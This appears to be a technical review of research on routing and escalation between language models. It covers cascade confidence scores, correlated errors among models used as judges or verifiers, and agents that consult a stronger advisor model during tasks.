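An escalation score can look good simply because it tracks how hard the questions are. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, devised controls for this. They asked a small model each question ten times, grouped answers with the same meaning and measured how much the answers varied. Most of the models were from Google's Gemma 3 family, and the large one had 12 billion parameters. The questions came from a set of arithmetic problems that the researchers generated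 and from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. The small model used on GSM8K had 1 billion parameters.

The main control uses question difficulty as the score. In the generated arithmetic, difficulty is the number of digits times the number of operations, which a simple program can compute from the question without calling a model. For GSM8K, it is the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

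| | Generated arithmetic, two runs | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the small model's errors, using disagreement | 0.83, 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AUROC for the small model's errors, using difficulty | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.65 |
| AUROC for rescues, using disagreement | 0.61, 0.67 | 0.73 |
| AUROC for rescues, using difficulty | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy of the large model alone | 66% | 48% |
| Accuracy with perfect escalation | 68% | 57% |

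Disagreement among a model's answers detected errors equally well on both sets. On the generated arithmetic, disagreement among ten answers did no better than a simple measure of difficulty, the count of digits and operations. On GSM8K, disagreement did far better than difficulty, and a second sample of 150 problems gave nearly the same result, 0.86 for disagreement against 0.62 for difficulty.

Finding the small model's errors is also easier than finding the errors that the large model would correct. The small model already answers the easiest questions correctly, and both models fail on the hardest, so most of the correctable errors are on questions of intermediate difficulty. A score that ranks questions by difficulty puts those that both models get wrong first. On GSM8K, the large model correctly answered 48% of all questions but only 32% of those that the small model got wrong.

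The last two rows of the table show how much escalation could have improved accuracy. Perfect escalation beats sending everything to the large model only on questions that the small model gets right and the large model gets wrong. These made up 2% of the generated arithmetic questions, so even perfect escalation could hardly have improved accuracy there. On GSM8K they made up 9%. Escalating the 56% of GSM8K questions with the most disagreement gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random.

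Pishehvar and colleagues estimate from the models' sizes that an answer from the large model costs as much as 12 from the small one. With ten small-model answers per question and large-model answers for 56% of questions, the cascade cost the equivalent of 16.7 small-model answers per question, more than calling the large model every time. With five small-model answers instead of ten, the AUROC hardly changed, the cost fell to 11.6 and accuracy was 52.0%. That is slightly cheaper than using the large model alone and 3.6 points more accurate, but the difference in accuracy is only nine questions out of 250, and the researchers chose the best settings using the same questions they used to measure accuracy.

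Small tests are unreliable. Running the same 96 arithmetic questions a second time changed the AUROC by 0.04. A score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.86 in a pilot with 15 questions, but 0.43, worse than chance, with 96 questions. Another method looked up similar past questions to predict whether the large model would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.91 on the generated arithmetic and 0.52 on GSM8K. Pishehvar and colleagues had predicted this drop because, on the arithmetic, the questions it found were mostly similar only in difficulty.

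On PopQA, a question set that covers many obscure people and things, the large model often couldn't correct the small model's errors. In small trial samples, the small model was right on 12% of questions and the large one on 28%, and both were wrong on 72%. Escalating all of the small model's errors would therefore have left about 82% of them uncorrected. The models mostly lacked the facts, and a better confidence score wouldn't change that. Such questions need a search tool or a person with access to the information, and calling a larger model only adds cost and delay.

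### How many models are worth having

Chen and colleagues used three models in FrugalGPT's tests but did not check whether the best pair would have done as well. Bouchard made that comparison with eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B, the cheapest, to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The five benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TriviaQA, MATH (competition mathematics), SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). None of the eight models is among the leading models of late 2026, and the best answered only 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

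He tested nine confidence scores. Five were simple calculations from token probabilities. Two came from small statistical models trained to predict whether the current answer was right, and two from models trained to predict how much better the next model would do. For each score, he split the questions in half at random 50 times. On one half, he tried every combination of models and thresholds to find the best one at each of 500 budgets. He then measured accuracy on the other half.

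The table gives the results in percentage points. The ranges cover the nine scores, averaged over budgets.

| Benchmark | Gain from a pair over the best affordable single model | Change from allowing a third model | Most that a third model could add at any budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.3 to 3.9 | −0.95 to +0.27 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 5.3 to 7.2 | −0.50 to +0.43 | 0.90 |
| MATH | 2.1 to 3.5 | −1.52 to −0.07 | 0.10 |
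| SimpleQA | 6.2 to 8.2 | −2.24 to −0.02 | 0.63 |
| LiveCodeBench | 4.7 to 7.3 | −0.21 to −0.01 | 0.09 |

Pairs of models beat single models on every benchmark with every score. Bouchard also allowed cascades of four and five models, giving 135 comparisons with the best pair. Using more than two models did not help in 118 of these comparisons, and the average gain never exceeded 0.43 points.

Allowing more models can lower accuracy because the search covers more combinations, and some of them fit the first half of the questions by luck. The cascades in the last column of the table were chosen and tested on the same questions, which removes this drop in accuracy. Even there, a third model adds less than one point of accuracy at any budget.

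Part of a pair's gain over a single model comes from spending more of the budget. If the budget is three cents per question and the two available models cost one cent and five, an operator limited to one model has to use the cheap one and leave two cents unspent. A cascade can spend them by escalating 40% of questions, and even random escalation would then raise accuracy if the second model is better. With one of the scores, the extra spending by pairs over single models was 35% to 60% of the budget, depending on the benchmark. Choosing cases by confidence has a smaller benefit. For the seven scores that measure confidence in the current answer, the gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, was 1.4 to 2.4 points on MMLU and 2.3 to 3.2 on TriviaQA.

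### Dividing a budget between thresholds

A cascade of three models has two thresholds, and an operator with a fixed budget must decide how much to spend at each. Bouchard proves that at the best setting, the expected accuracy gained per dollar is the same at every threshold. The calculation uses the cases that score exactly at the threshold, and the cost includes any further escalation.

For example, suppose escalating a case at the first threshold adds 0.10 expected right answers and costs $0.001, while escalating one at the second adds 0.20 and costs $0.01. The first threshold then yields 100 right answers per dollar and the second yields 20. Escalating one fewer case at the second threshold loses 0.20 right answers but frees enough money for ten more escalations at the first, which add 1.0. The operator should keep shifting money until the two yields are equal. Equal yields don't guarantee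 the best setting, but a search based on this condition came within 0.12 points of the exhaustive search's accuracy on the test questions.

The common yield also shows the cost per error that a budget implies. If the last dollar spent produces 50 more right answers, the operator is in effect treating each error as costing two cents. An operator whose errors cost $100 each should spend far more on escalation.

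### Why a third model adds so little

Bouchard also derives a formula for how much a confidence score gains over random escalation. For two models, and averaged over all escalation rates,

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − 0.5).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first and second models. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's score for its own answers, and A₂ is the AUROC of that same score for the second model's answers. The second term is subtracted because, if the score is also low on questions the second model gets wrong, the cascade sends that model questions it can't answer.

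Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 80%. A score with an AUROC of 0.80 for the first model and 0.60 for the second gains 0.24 × 0.30 − 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.056, or 5.6 points. A score with an AUROC of 0.90 for both gains only 3.2 points, although it is better at detecting the first model's errors. An operator who compares scores only by how well they detect those errors would choose the score with the smaller gain.

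Bouchard simulated better scores to see whether they would make a third model worthwhile. The real scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 for the first model in the chosen pairs. When the simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.90 and reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks and nothing on LiveCodeBench.

He then made the simulated scores depend partly on how many of the other seven models had got the question wrong, while keeping the AUROC at 0.90. As he increased the weight on this shared difficulty, the benefit of a third model disappeared, and at the highest weight he could use, adding one made results slightly worse on every benchmark. At that weight, escalating by the first model's score did worse on average than escalating at random on MATH and SimpleQA. Pairs still beat single models, but by a smaller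 margin.

Bouchard built these scores from the known answers, so they illustrate a mechanism and don't show what a real score could achieve. But real scores do reflect some difficulty that the models share. On MMLU, one score had an AUROC of 0.80 for the first model's answers and 0.68 for the second's. Whether another tier is worth having therefore depends largely on how much the models' errors overlap.

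Despite these results, a strong model may still be worth placing between a cheap one and a person, because the human reviews it saves can cover its cost even if it adds no accuracy. People may also get different questions wrong than the models do, in which case escalating to a person could improve accuracy much more than adding a third model did here.

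## Measurements of the errors that models share

In Bouchard's simulation, a third model added no value once it shared enough of the other two models' errors. Shared errors also limit any system that uses one model to check another, because the checking model can catch only the mistakes it doesn't make itself.

Suppose an agent and an advisor both answer a question, and the system accepts the answer if they agree and sends the case to a person if they don't. Each model is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If they give the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, as they would if each picked at random among three wrong options, the system accepts a wrong answer in about 0.33% of all cases. But if the advisor is wrong on 60% of the cases the agent gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer in 80% of those, the system accepts a wrong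 answer in 4.8% of all cases.

| Share of all cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.33% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.67% | 1.2% |
| One right, one wrong | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| Sent to a person | 18.7% | 9.2% |
| **Wrong answers among accepted cases** | **0.4%** | **5.3%** |

When the models' errors overlap, 5.3% of accepted cases are wrong, and no person reviews them. The escalation rate also falls by half, so an operator who looked only at the cost of review would prefer the worse pair of models.

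### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two models give the same answer. It is a poor measure of shared errors because accurate models agree mostly on correct answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. At 99% accuracy, they would agree on 98%, more than the overlapping pair in the table, even though they would share no more errors than expected by chance.

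An alternative measure is how often the models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. In the example, it is 80%. This measure alone can't give the rate of accepted errors because it leaves out how often both models are wrong.

The correlation between errors supplies the missing part. Mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and compute the ordinary correlation ρ between the two models' marks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula that connects it to joint errors. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

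share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example, a correlation of 0.556 gives 0.01 + 0.556 × 0.09 = 0.06, which is 60% of the agent's errors. For ratings and forecasts, researchers instead correlate the residuals, which are the differences between each model's number and the true one.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, adjusts agreement for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

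The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. With four answer options, the overlapping pair has an observed agreement of 0.908 and an expected agreement of 0.813, so its similarity is 0.51. A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more often than independent models would. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as nearly alike.

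### How much models overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected answers from more than 350 models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

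The chance figures assume that models are equally likely to pick each wrong option. A single especially plausible wrong option would raise agreement even between models with nothing else in common, so the comparison shows that errors coincide but doesn't show that shared training is the cause. Shared errors affect an operator the same way whatever their cause.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their joint errors about 13 points more often than two average models. Some of this agreement had no visible explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both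 got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared those ratings with their own. The models' differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without a reference solution. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and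 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, 51% to 41%.

Kim and colleagues found that each model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer. An operator who uses a stronger model to check a cheap model's accepted answers therefore risks overestimating the cheap model's accuracy.

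Voting among models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

The overlap in the worked example is realistic for recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, the three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Because there were only two possible verdicts, models that were wrong on the same pair always chose the same wrong answer.

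Forecasts give an even higher figure, but it is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77, or 0.78 excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. Subtracting the same outcome from two models' forecasts is alone enough to raise the correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief. The 0.77 therefore overstates how much the models have in common and can't be used in the formula for joint errors above.

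### Confident errors in a cascade

Shared errors do the most damage when the cheap model is confident, because a cascade accepts its confident answers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with a cheap judge called Jev. Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They compared it with three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 judgments from seven human-rated benchmarks. Each judgment applied one grading criterion to one piece of work, such as a learner's essay, a chemistry answer or a chatbot's reply. They divided the material into nine sets, two with yes-or-no criteria and seven with graded scales.

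Jev looked like a good first tier. It cost six cents to run on all nine sets, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. In 27 comparisons of accuracy, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. Its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones on six of the seven graded sets, though weakly, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.70. On the seventh set, the essays, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance.

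Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each graded set, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, 50.3% would have done so. This baseline is high because it already allows for shared strictness. For each error, it uses how often the language model gave the same wrong level to other work with the same criterion and the same human rating.

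Changing how the language models worked made little difference:

| Language models used | Repeated Jev's confident errors | Expected if independent | Largest gain of a cascade over the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpensive, one criterion at a time | 96.0% | 50.3% | 2.0 points |
| Inexpensive, all criteria at once | 96.8% | 50.7% | 2.6 points |
| Inexpensive, high reasoning effort | 97.2% | 51.2% | 2.7 points |
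| Costlier models from the same developers | 94.8% | 52.0% | 1.7 points |

The gains in the last column are optimistic because they come from the best of the nine sets, and the thresholds were chosen on the same data used to measure accuracy. In the last row, the comparison is with the best single judge from either price range. When Rao and Callison-Burch chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the cascades in the first row gained at most 1.5 points and did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. There was little accuracy to gain because, on each graded set, the best cascade accepted at most 14 verdicts that Jev got right and the next model got wrong.

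On seven of the nine sets, a cascade still matched the best language model for less than half its cost. But a stricter threshold would have fixed few of Jev's confident errors. In 96% of those cases, the next tier would have returned the same wrong verdict, so only sending them to a person could have helped.

A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%, and cascades that began with it gained at most 1.7 points. Unlike with the first decision model, the gain was small partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

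Some of these "errors" are open to dispute. Six of the seven graded sets had several human raters per item, and those raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors in those sets. On those items, the models may have shared a defensible reading that lost the raters' vote. The judges also used rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote, while the human raters used each benchmark's own instructions, so the models may all have been unaware of the same conventions. The small gains from cascades depend on the same labels and were measured without a flagship model as the second tier.

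### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models may fail together because some questions are hard or because the answer key is wrong. If both models get a hard question wrong, the system still accepts a real error. A wrong key, however, can mark correct answers from both models as errors and so inflate the measured overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the first objection with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had answers from 100 people, and Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much those people disagreed. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes every other source of overlap, the correlation fell to 0.06.

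Nine independent judges with these error rates would have been right about 94% of the time by majority vote, but the actual judges were right 72% of the time. Difficulty explained 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items into finer groups. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. But items that are easy for people may still be hard for models, so these tests can't rule out that such items account for some of the shared errors.

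Hossain and colleagues tried to cover that case by measuring difficulty with weaker, openly available models. The average correlation between six leading models rose only from 0.465 to 0.467. This is a weak test, because the weaker models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, so this measure of difficulty could not have explained much of the overlap among the leading models' errors.

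Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem, especially for accurate models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched an earlier re-annotation to 5,984 questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark behind Kim and colleagues' HELM data. The re-annotation had flagged 6.25% of them. In the worst case, every flagged question has a wrong key and both models give the same correct answer. For two models that are marked wrong together on 20% of questions, the flagged questions would then raise agreement on joint errors from 33% to 54%, not far below the observed 60%. For weaker models marked wrong together on 40%, agreement would rise only to 44%. Wrong keys could therefore also produce part of the trend toward more overlap among accurate models. They explain less of the Hugging Face result. If two models fail together on half of those questions and the share of wrong keys is similar, agreement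 would rise from 13% to about 24%, well short of the observed 42%.

Wrong labels could also explain the correlation of 0.56 among leading models. If 5% of the RewardBench pairs had the wrong label and each judge also made independent errors on 3% of pairs, measured accuracy would be 92% and the correlation would be 0.59. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they did this with the weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. Their second benchmark, a set of 300 pairs about safety, is better evidence that leading models share errors. The three leading models were right on 71% of those pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Bad labels alone could produce that only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong.

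*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports this with a direct audit of the answer key for a set of Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The audit flagged 5.5% of the answers, and removing them changed the average error that models shared on an item by 5.3%. Models therefore do share errors, but the published figures for the most accurate models are probably too high until someone corrects the answer keys.

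### Advisors from other developers

An operator might try to reduce the overlap by choosing an advisor from another developer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much more often an answer was right if a verifier had accepted it. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

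*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every verifier was more likely to accept its own wrong answers to questions about medical images than those of other models, even when the source of the answers was hidden. The paper controlled for the question, for how readily each model accepted answers in general and for how convincing each model's errors were, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the difference.

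Using different models avoids having a model check its own work, but any further benefit is less clear. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using small classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

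By the formula for joint errors, if two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the checker from the other developer accepts 25% of false claims, the share at the lower correlation is 9.5%, and most of the gain is lost. A checker from a different developer is therefore worth choosing only if it is about as accurate.

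Choosing leading models from different developers may hardly reduce the errors they share. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The errors of leading and weaker models overlapped much less, but the weaker models were also wrong much more often. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of independent votes on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok trio.

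*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit in a small experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted 150 errors in them. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, with no significant difference, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The study used an automatic matcher to count the errors found, and the 56.7% figure comes from one of the best combinations of runs.

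### Advisors that do not see the agent's answer

Showing the advisor the agent's answer creates more shared errors. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, had 12 open models answer questions alone and then review one another's full solutions, in 96 combinations of author and reviewer. They told the reviewers that the solution might be wrong. When the reviewer had answered a question correctly alone and the author had got it wrong, the final answer was right only 40% of the time if the reviewer was the stronger model, and 17% if it was the weaker one.

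In one case, the question required counting the primes up to 31. The author's list stopped at 29. The reviewer had counted correctly on its own. In its review, it wrote down the right limit but copied the author's incomplete list and gave the wrong total.

Review beat the stronger model working alone in only nine of the 96 combinations. A simple program that chose between the two models' independent answers was 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one, and it cost less in every pair. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, with extended reasoning mostly switched off, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current leading models. Zhang and Shrestha cite a similar result from a test of stronger systems, in which Claude's review raised the pass rate of OpenAI's coding agent Codex from 71.6% to 89.7%, but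 Claude alone reached 91.4%.

In the worked example, the advisor does not see the agent's answer. It is right in 40% of the cases the agent gets wrong, or 4% of all cases, and each of these disagreements goes to a person. If the advisor saw the agent's answer and switched to it in 60% of these cases, accepted errors would rise from 4.8% to 7.2% of all cases.

Warnings have mixed results. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 categorized cases. Showing it a wrong earlier label, along with other details of the earlier judgment, raised its agreement with that label from 11.4% to 18.7%, and a warning removed most of the increase. Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers received a similar warning but still followed the author.

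The remedy is easy to apply to single questions, where a developer can ask the advisor first and compare the answers afterwards. It is harder to apply when an agent is in the middle of a task, because the advisor needs to know what the agent has already done. Anthropic's advisor tool forwards the full transcript, including any mistaken reasoning. A developer could instead send the task and the current files, ask the advisor for the next step and compare it with the agent's plan, but the files may already contain the agent's mistake.

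### Checks that run code or consult sources

Running a program gives a result that doesn't depend on any model's opinion, but someone still has to decide what the result should be. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it may build the same mistake into both. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%, and asking the model to reason step by step did not help. Both rates are low partly because the researchers kept only faults that were hard to detect. Writing the tests before the code is an easy change, but the better tests still missed most of these faults.

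A source can correct a mistake that two models share if the source is right and the models follow it. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested the effect of a wrong source by having models grade students' physics answers, sometimes with a deliberately false reference solution. The models followed the false solution and gave some correct answers almost no marks. The correlation between Claude's ranking of the answers and the human graders' was 0.89 with a correct solution and 0.72 with the false one. If the agent and the advisor consult the same faulty document, their agreement is not further evidence that the answer is right.

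Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs neither a source nor an answer key. The system asks each model about a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst comparison, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check proved that at least 11% were. The check can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. To find those errors, an operator needs outside evidence, such as people checking a random sample of accepted cases.

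## Experiments with agents that consult a stronger model during a task

An agent fixing a software bug may read files, edit code and run tests for dozens of steps before it reaches a problem it can't solve. By then a router has already chosen the model, and a cascade would mean paying for two complete attempts. The executor, which is the cheap model running the task, can instead consult a stronger model as an advisor. This helps only if the executor asks in time and acts on the advice.

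### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic published results for two executors when it launched its advisor tool in April 2026. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, adding Opus 4.6 as an advisor raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, an Opus advisor raised the score of the cheaper Haiku 4.5 from 19.7% to 41.2%. Sonnet alone scored higher than this pair but cost more than six times as much.

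The two setups in the programming comparison differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet used extended reasoning when it worked alone but not when it had an advisor, and only the version with an advisor received Anthropic's suggested coding instructions. Some of the saving may therefore come from switching off extended reasoning.

Having the advisor read the transcript can cost much more than having it write the advice. According to Anthropic, a typical consultation produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including the advisor's reasoning. But the advisor also reads the whole transcript, which grows as the task goes on. At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices given earlier, writing 1,800 tokens costs $0.07 and reading a 100,000-token transcript costs $0.80. Storing the transcript between calls reduces the reading cost, but Anthropic estimates that storage saves money overall only from about the third call.

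Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the documentation for its coding assistant Claude Code, lists when the agent usually consults the stronger model: before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before declaring the task finished. Users can ask for a consultation in their instructions, but no setting forces consultations or limits their number.

### Learning when to ask

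In *Ask Your Advisor*, Pascal Sowietzki and colleagues at ETH Zurich had a small separate program, ARIA, rather than the executor, decide when to consult the advisor. The executor was Gemini 3 Flash and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARIA could call the advisor before the executor's next instruction, when the agent had stalled and needed a new plan, or just before the agent delivered the result.

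At each decision point, ARIA looks at three facts:

- how far the task has got (the first decision point, the next two, a later one or final delivery)
- what the latest executed step produced (nothing yet, clean output or an error)
- whether the advisor has already given advice on this task

These give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. ARIA doesn't use the executor's confidence at all. It learns from complete practice runs, each of which earns

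reward = success − price × number of consultations,

where success is 1 or 0. For each state, ARIA records the average reward that followed when it consulted and when it stayed silent, counting only consultations from that point on. If consulting in a state led to an average of 0.45 and silence to 0.40, the finished policy consults whenever it meets that state. Each policy trained on about 150 to 160 runs, with some choices made at random so that it could compare both options.

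The researchers tested the policies on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), 50 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) and 40 from τ²-bench (customer service with a simulated customer). They ran every method three times and allowed at most four consultations per task.

| Who or what decides when to ask | SWE-bench: solved | SWE-bench: cost of 50 tasks | Terminal-Bench: solved | τ²-bench: solved |
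|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, cheap model works alone | 18.0% | $11.48 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| The orchestrating model | 29.3% | $15.77 | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Chance | 28.0% | $17.33 | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Fixed rule: start, end and stalls | 41.3% | $21.50 | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| Every decision point, up to four calls | 34.0% | $21.39 | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Nobody, strong model works alone | 62.0% | $45.90 | 51.3% | 98.3% |

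On SWE-bench, ARIA closed about two thirds of the gap between the two models at about half the strong model's cost. Much of this gain came from when it consulted the strong model. ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks than random timing did, with a similar number of consultations per task (2.78 versus 2.53). Its lead over the fixed rule was about three tasks out of 50, which could be chance. On Terminal-Bench, where the tasks have less in common, learned timing did no better than the fixed rule.

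Methods that choose a model for the whole task were less cost-effective. FrugalGPT's cascade and the RouteLLM router solved 31.3% and 30.0% of the SWE-bench tasks at about ARIA's cost. AutoMix, a cascade in which the cheap model checks its own work, solved 52.0% but cost $59.68, more than giving every task to the strong model.

The orchestrating model, which plans the work and issues the instructions, could also choose to call the advisor. It did so only 0.41 times per SWE-bench task, and 77% of those calls came in the last third of the run, compared with 47% of ARIA's calls. Anthropic has also seen executors ask too rarely. Reminding Haiku executors to consult before their second turn, if they hadn't already, raised their pass rate by about 7 points. But an early reminder lowered performance by 3 to 4 points on work where the executor would normally have waited until at least the seventh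 turn, perhaps because the advisor had too little information.

The best time to ask also depends on the type of work. ARIA made 53.5% of its calls just before delivery on SWE-bench, while on τ²-bench 82.2% came in the later steps before delivery. The random choices made during training allow a direct estimate of the value of a final check. When the latest output on a SWE-bench task was clean and the agent had not yet asked for advice, consulting before delivery raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points (95% interval: 15 to 85). This may explain why asking at every decision point did badly with a limit of four calls, since the calls could run out before the final check.

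### What the price of advice implies

On SWE-bench, Sowietzki and colleagues set the penalty for a consultation at 0.029 of a solved task, so advice had to raise the chance of success by about 3 percentage points to be worth requesting. The average consultation cost $0.049, so this penalty values a solved task at about $1.66, far less than most organizations would pay to have a bug fixed. Higher penalties made ARIA cheaper to run but much less successful. At five times the penalty, it solved only 29.3% of the tasks for $16.63.

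Nobody tested a lower price, but one experiment tested more frequent advice. Asking at every decision point, with a limit of ten calls, solved 54.7% of the SWE-bench tasks for $27.81. Each additional solved task cost about $1.70 compared with ARIA. Switching from frequent advice to the strong model alone cost about $5 per additional solved task. An operator who values a solved task at $3 would therefore do better with frequent advice than with ARIA's policy, and one who values it at $20 would do better giving the whole task to the strong model. If failed tasks go to a person paid $50 an hour, the strong model is the cheapest of these options once a repair takes more than about six minutes, assuming that someone notices the failure.

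The extra advice didn't help on every benchmark. On τ²-bench, raising the limit from four consultations to ten lowered the success rate. The 50 test tasks from Terminal-Bench included 15 that neither model had ever solved alone. Further consultation on such tasks is likely to add cost without producing a solution, but ARIA has no option to stop and call a person.

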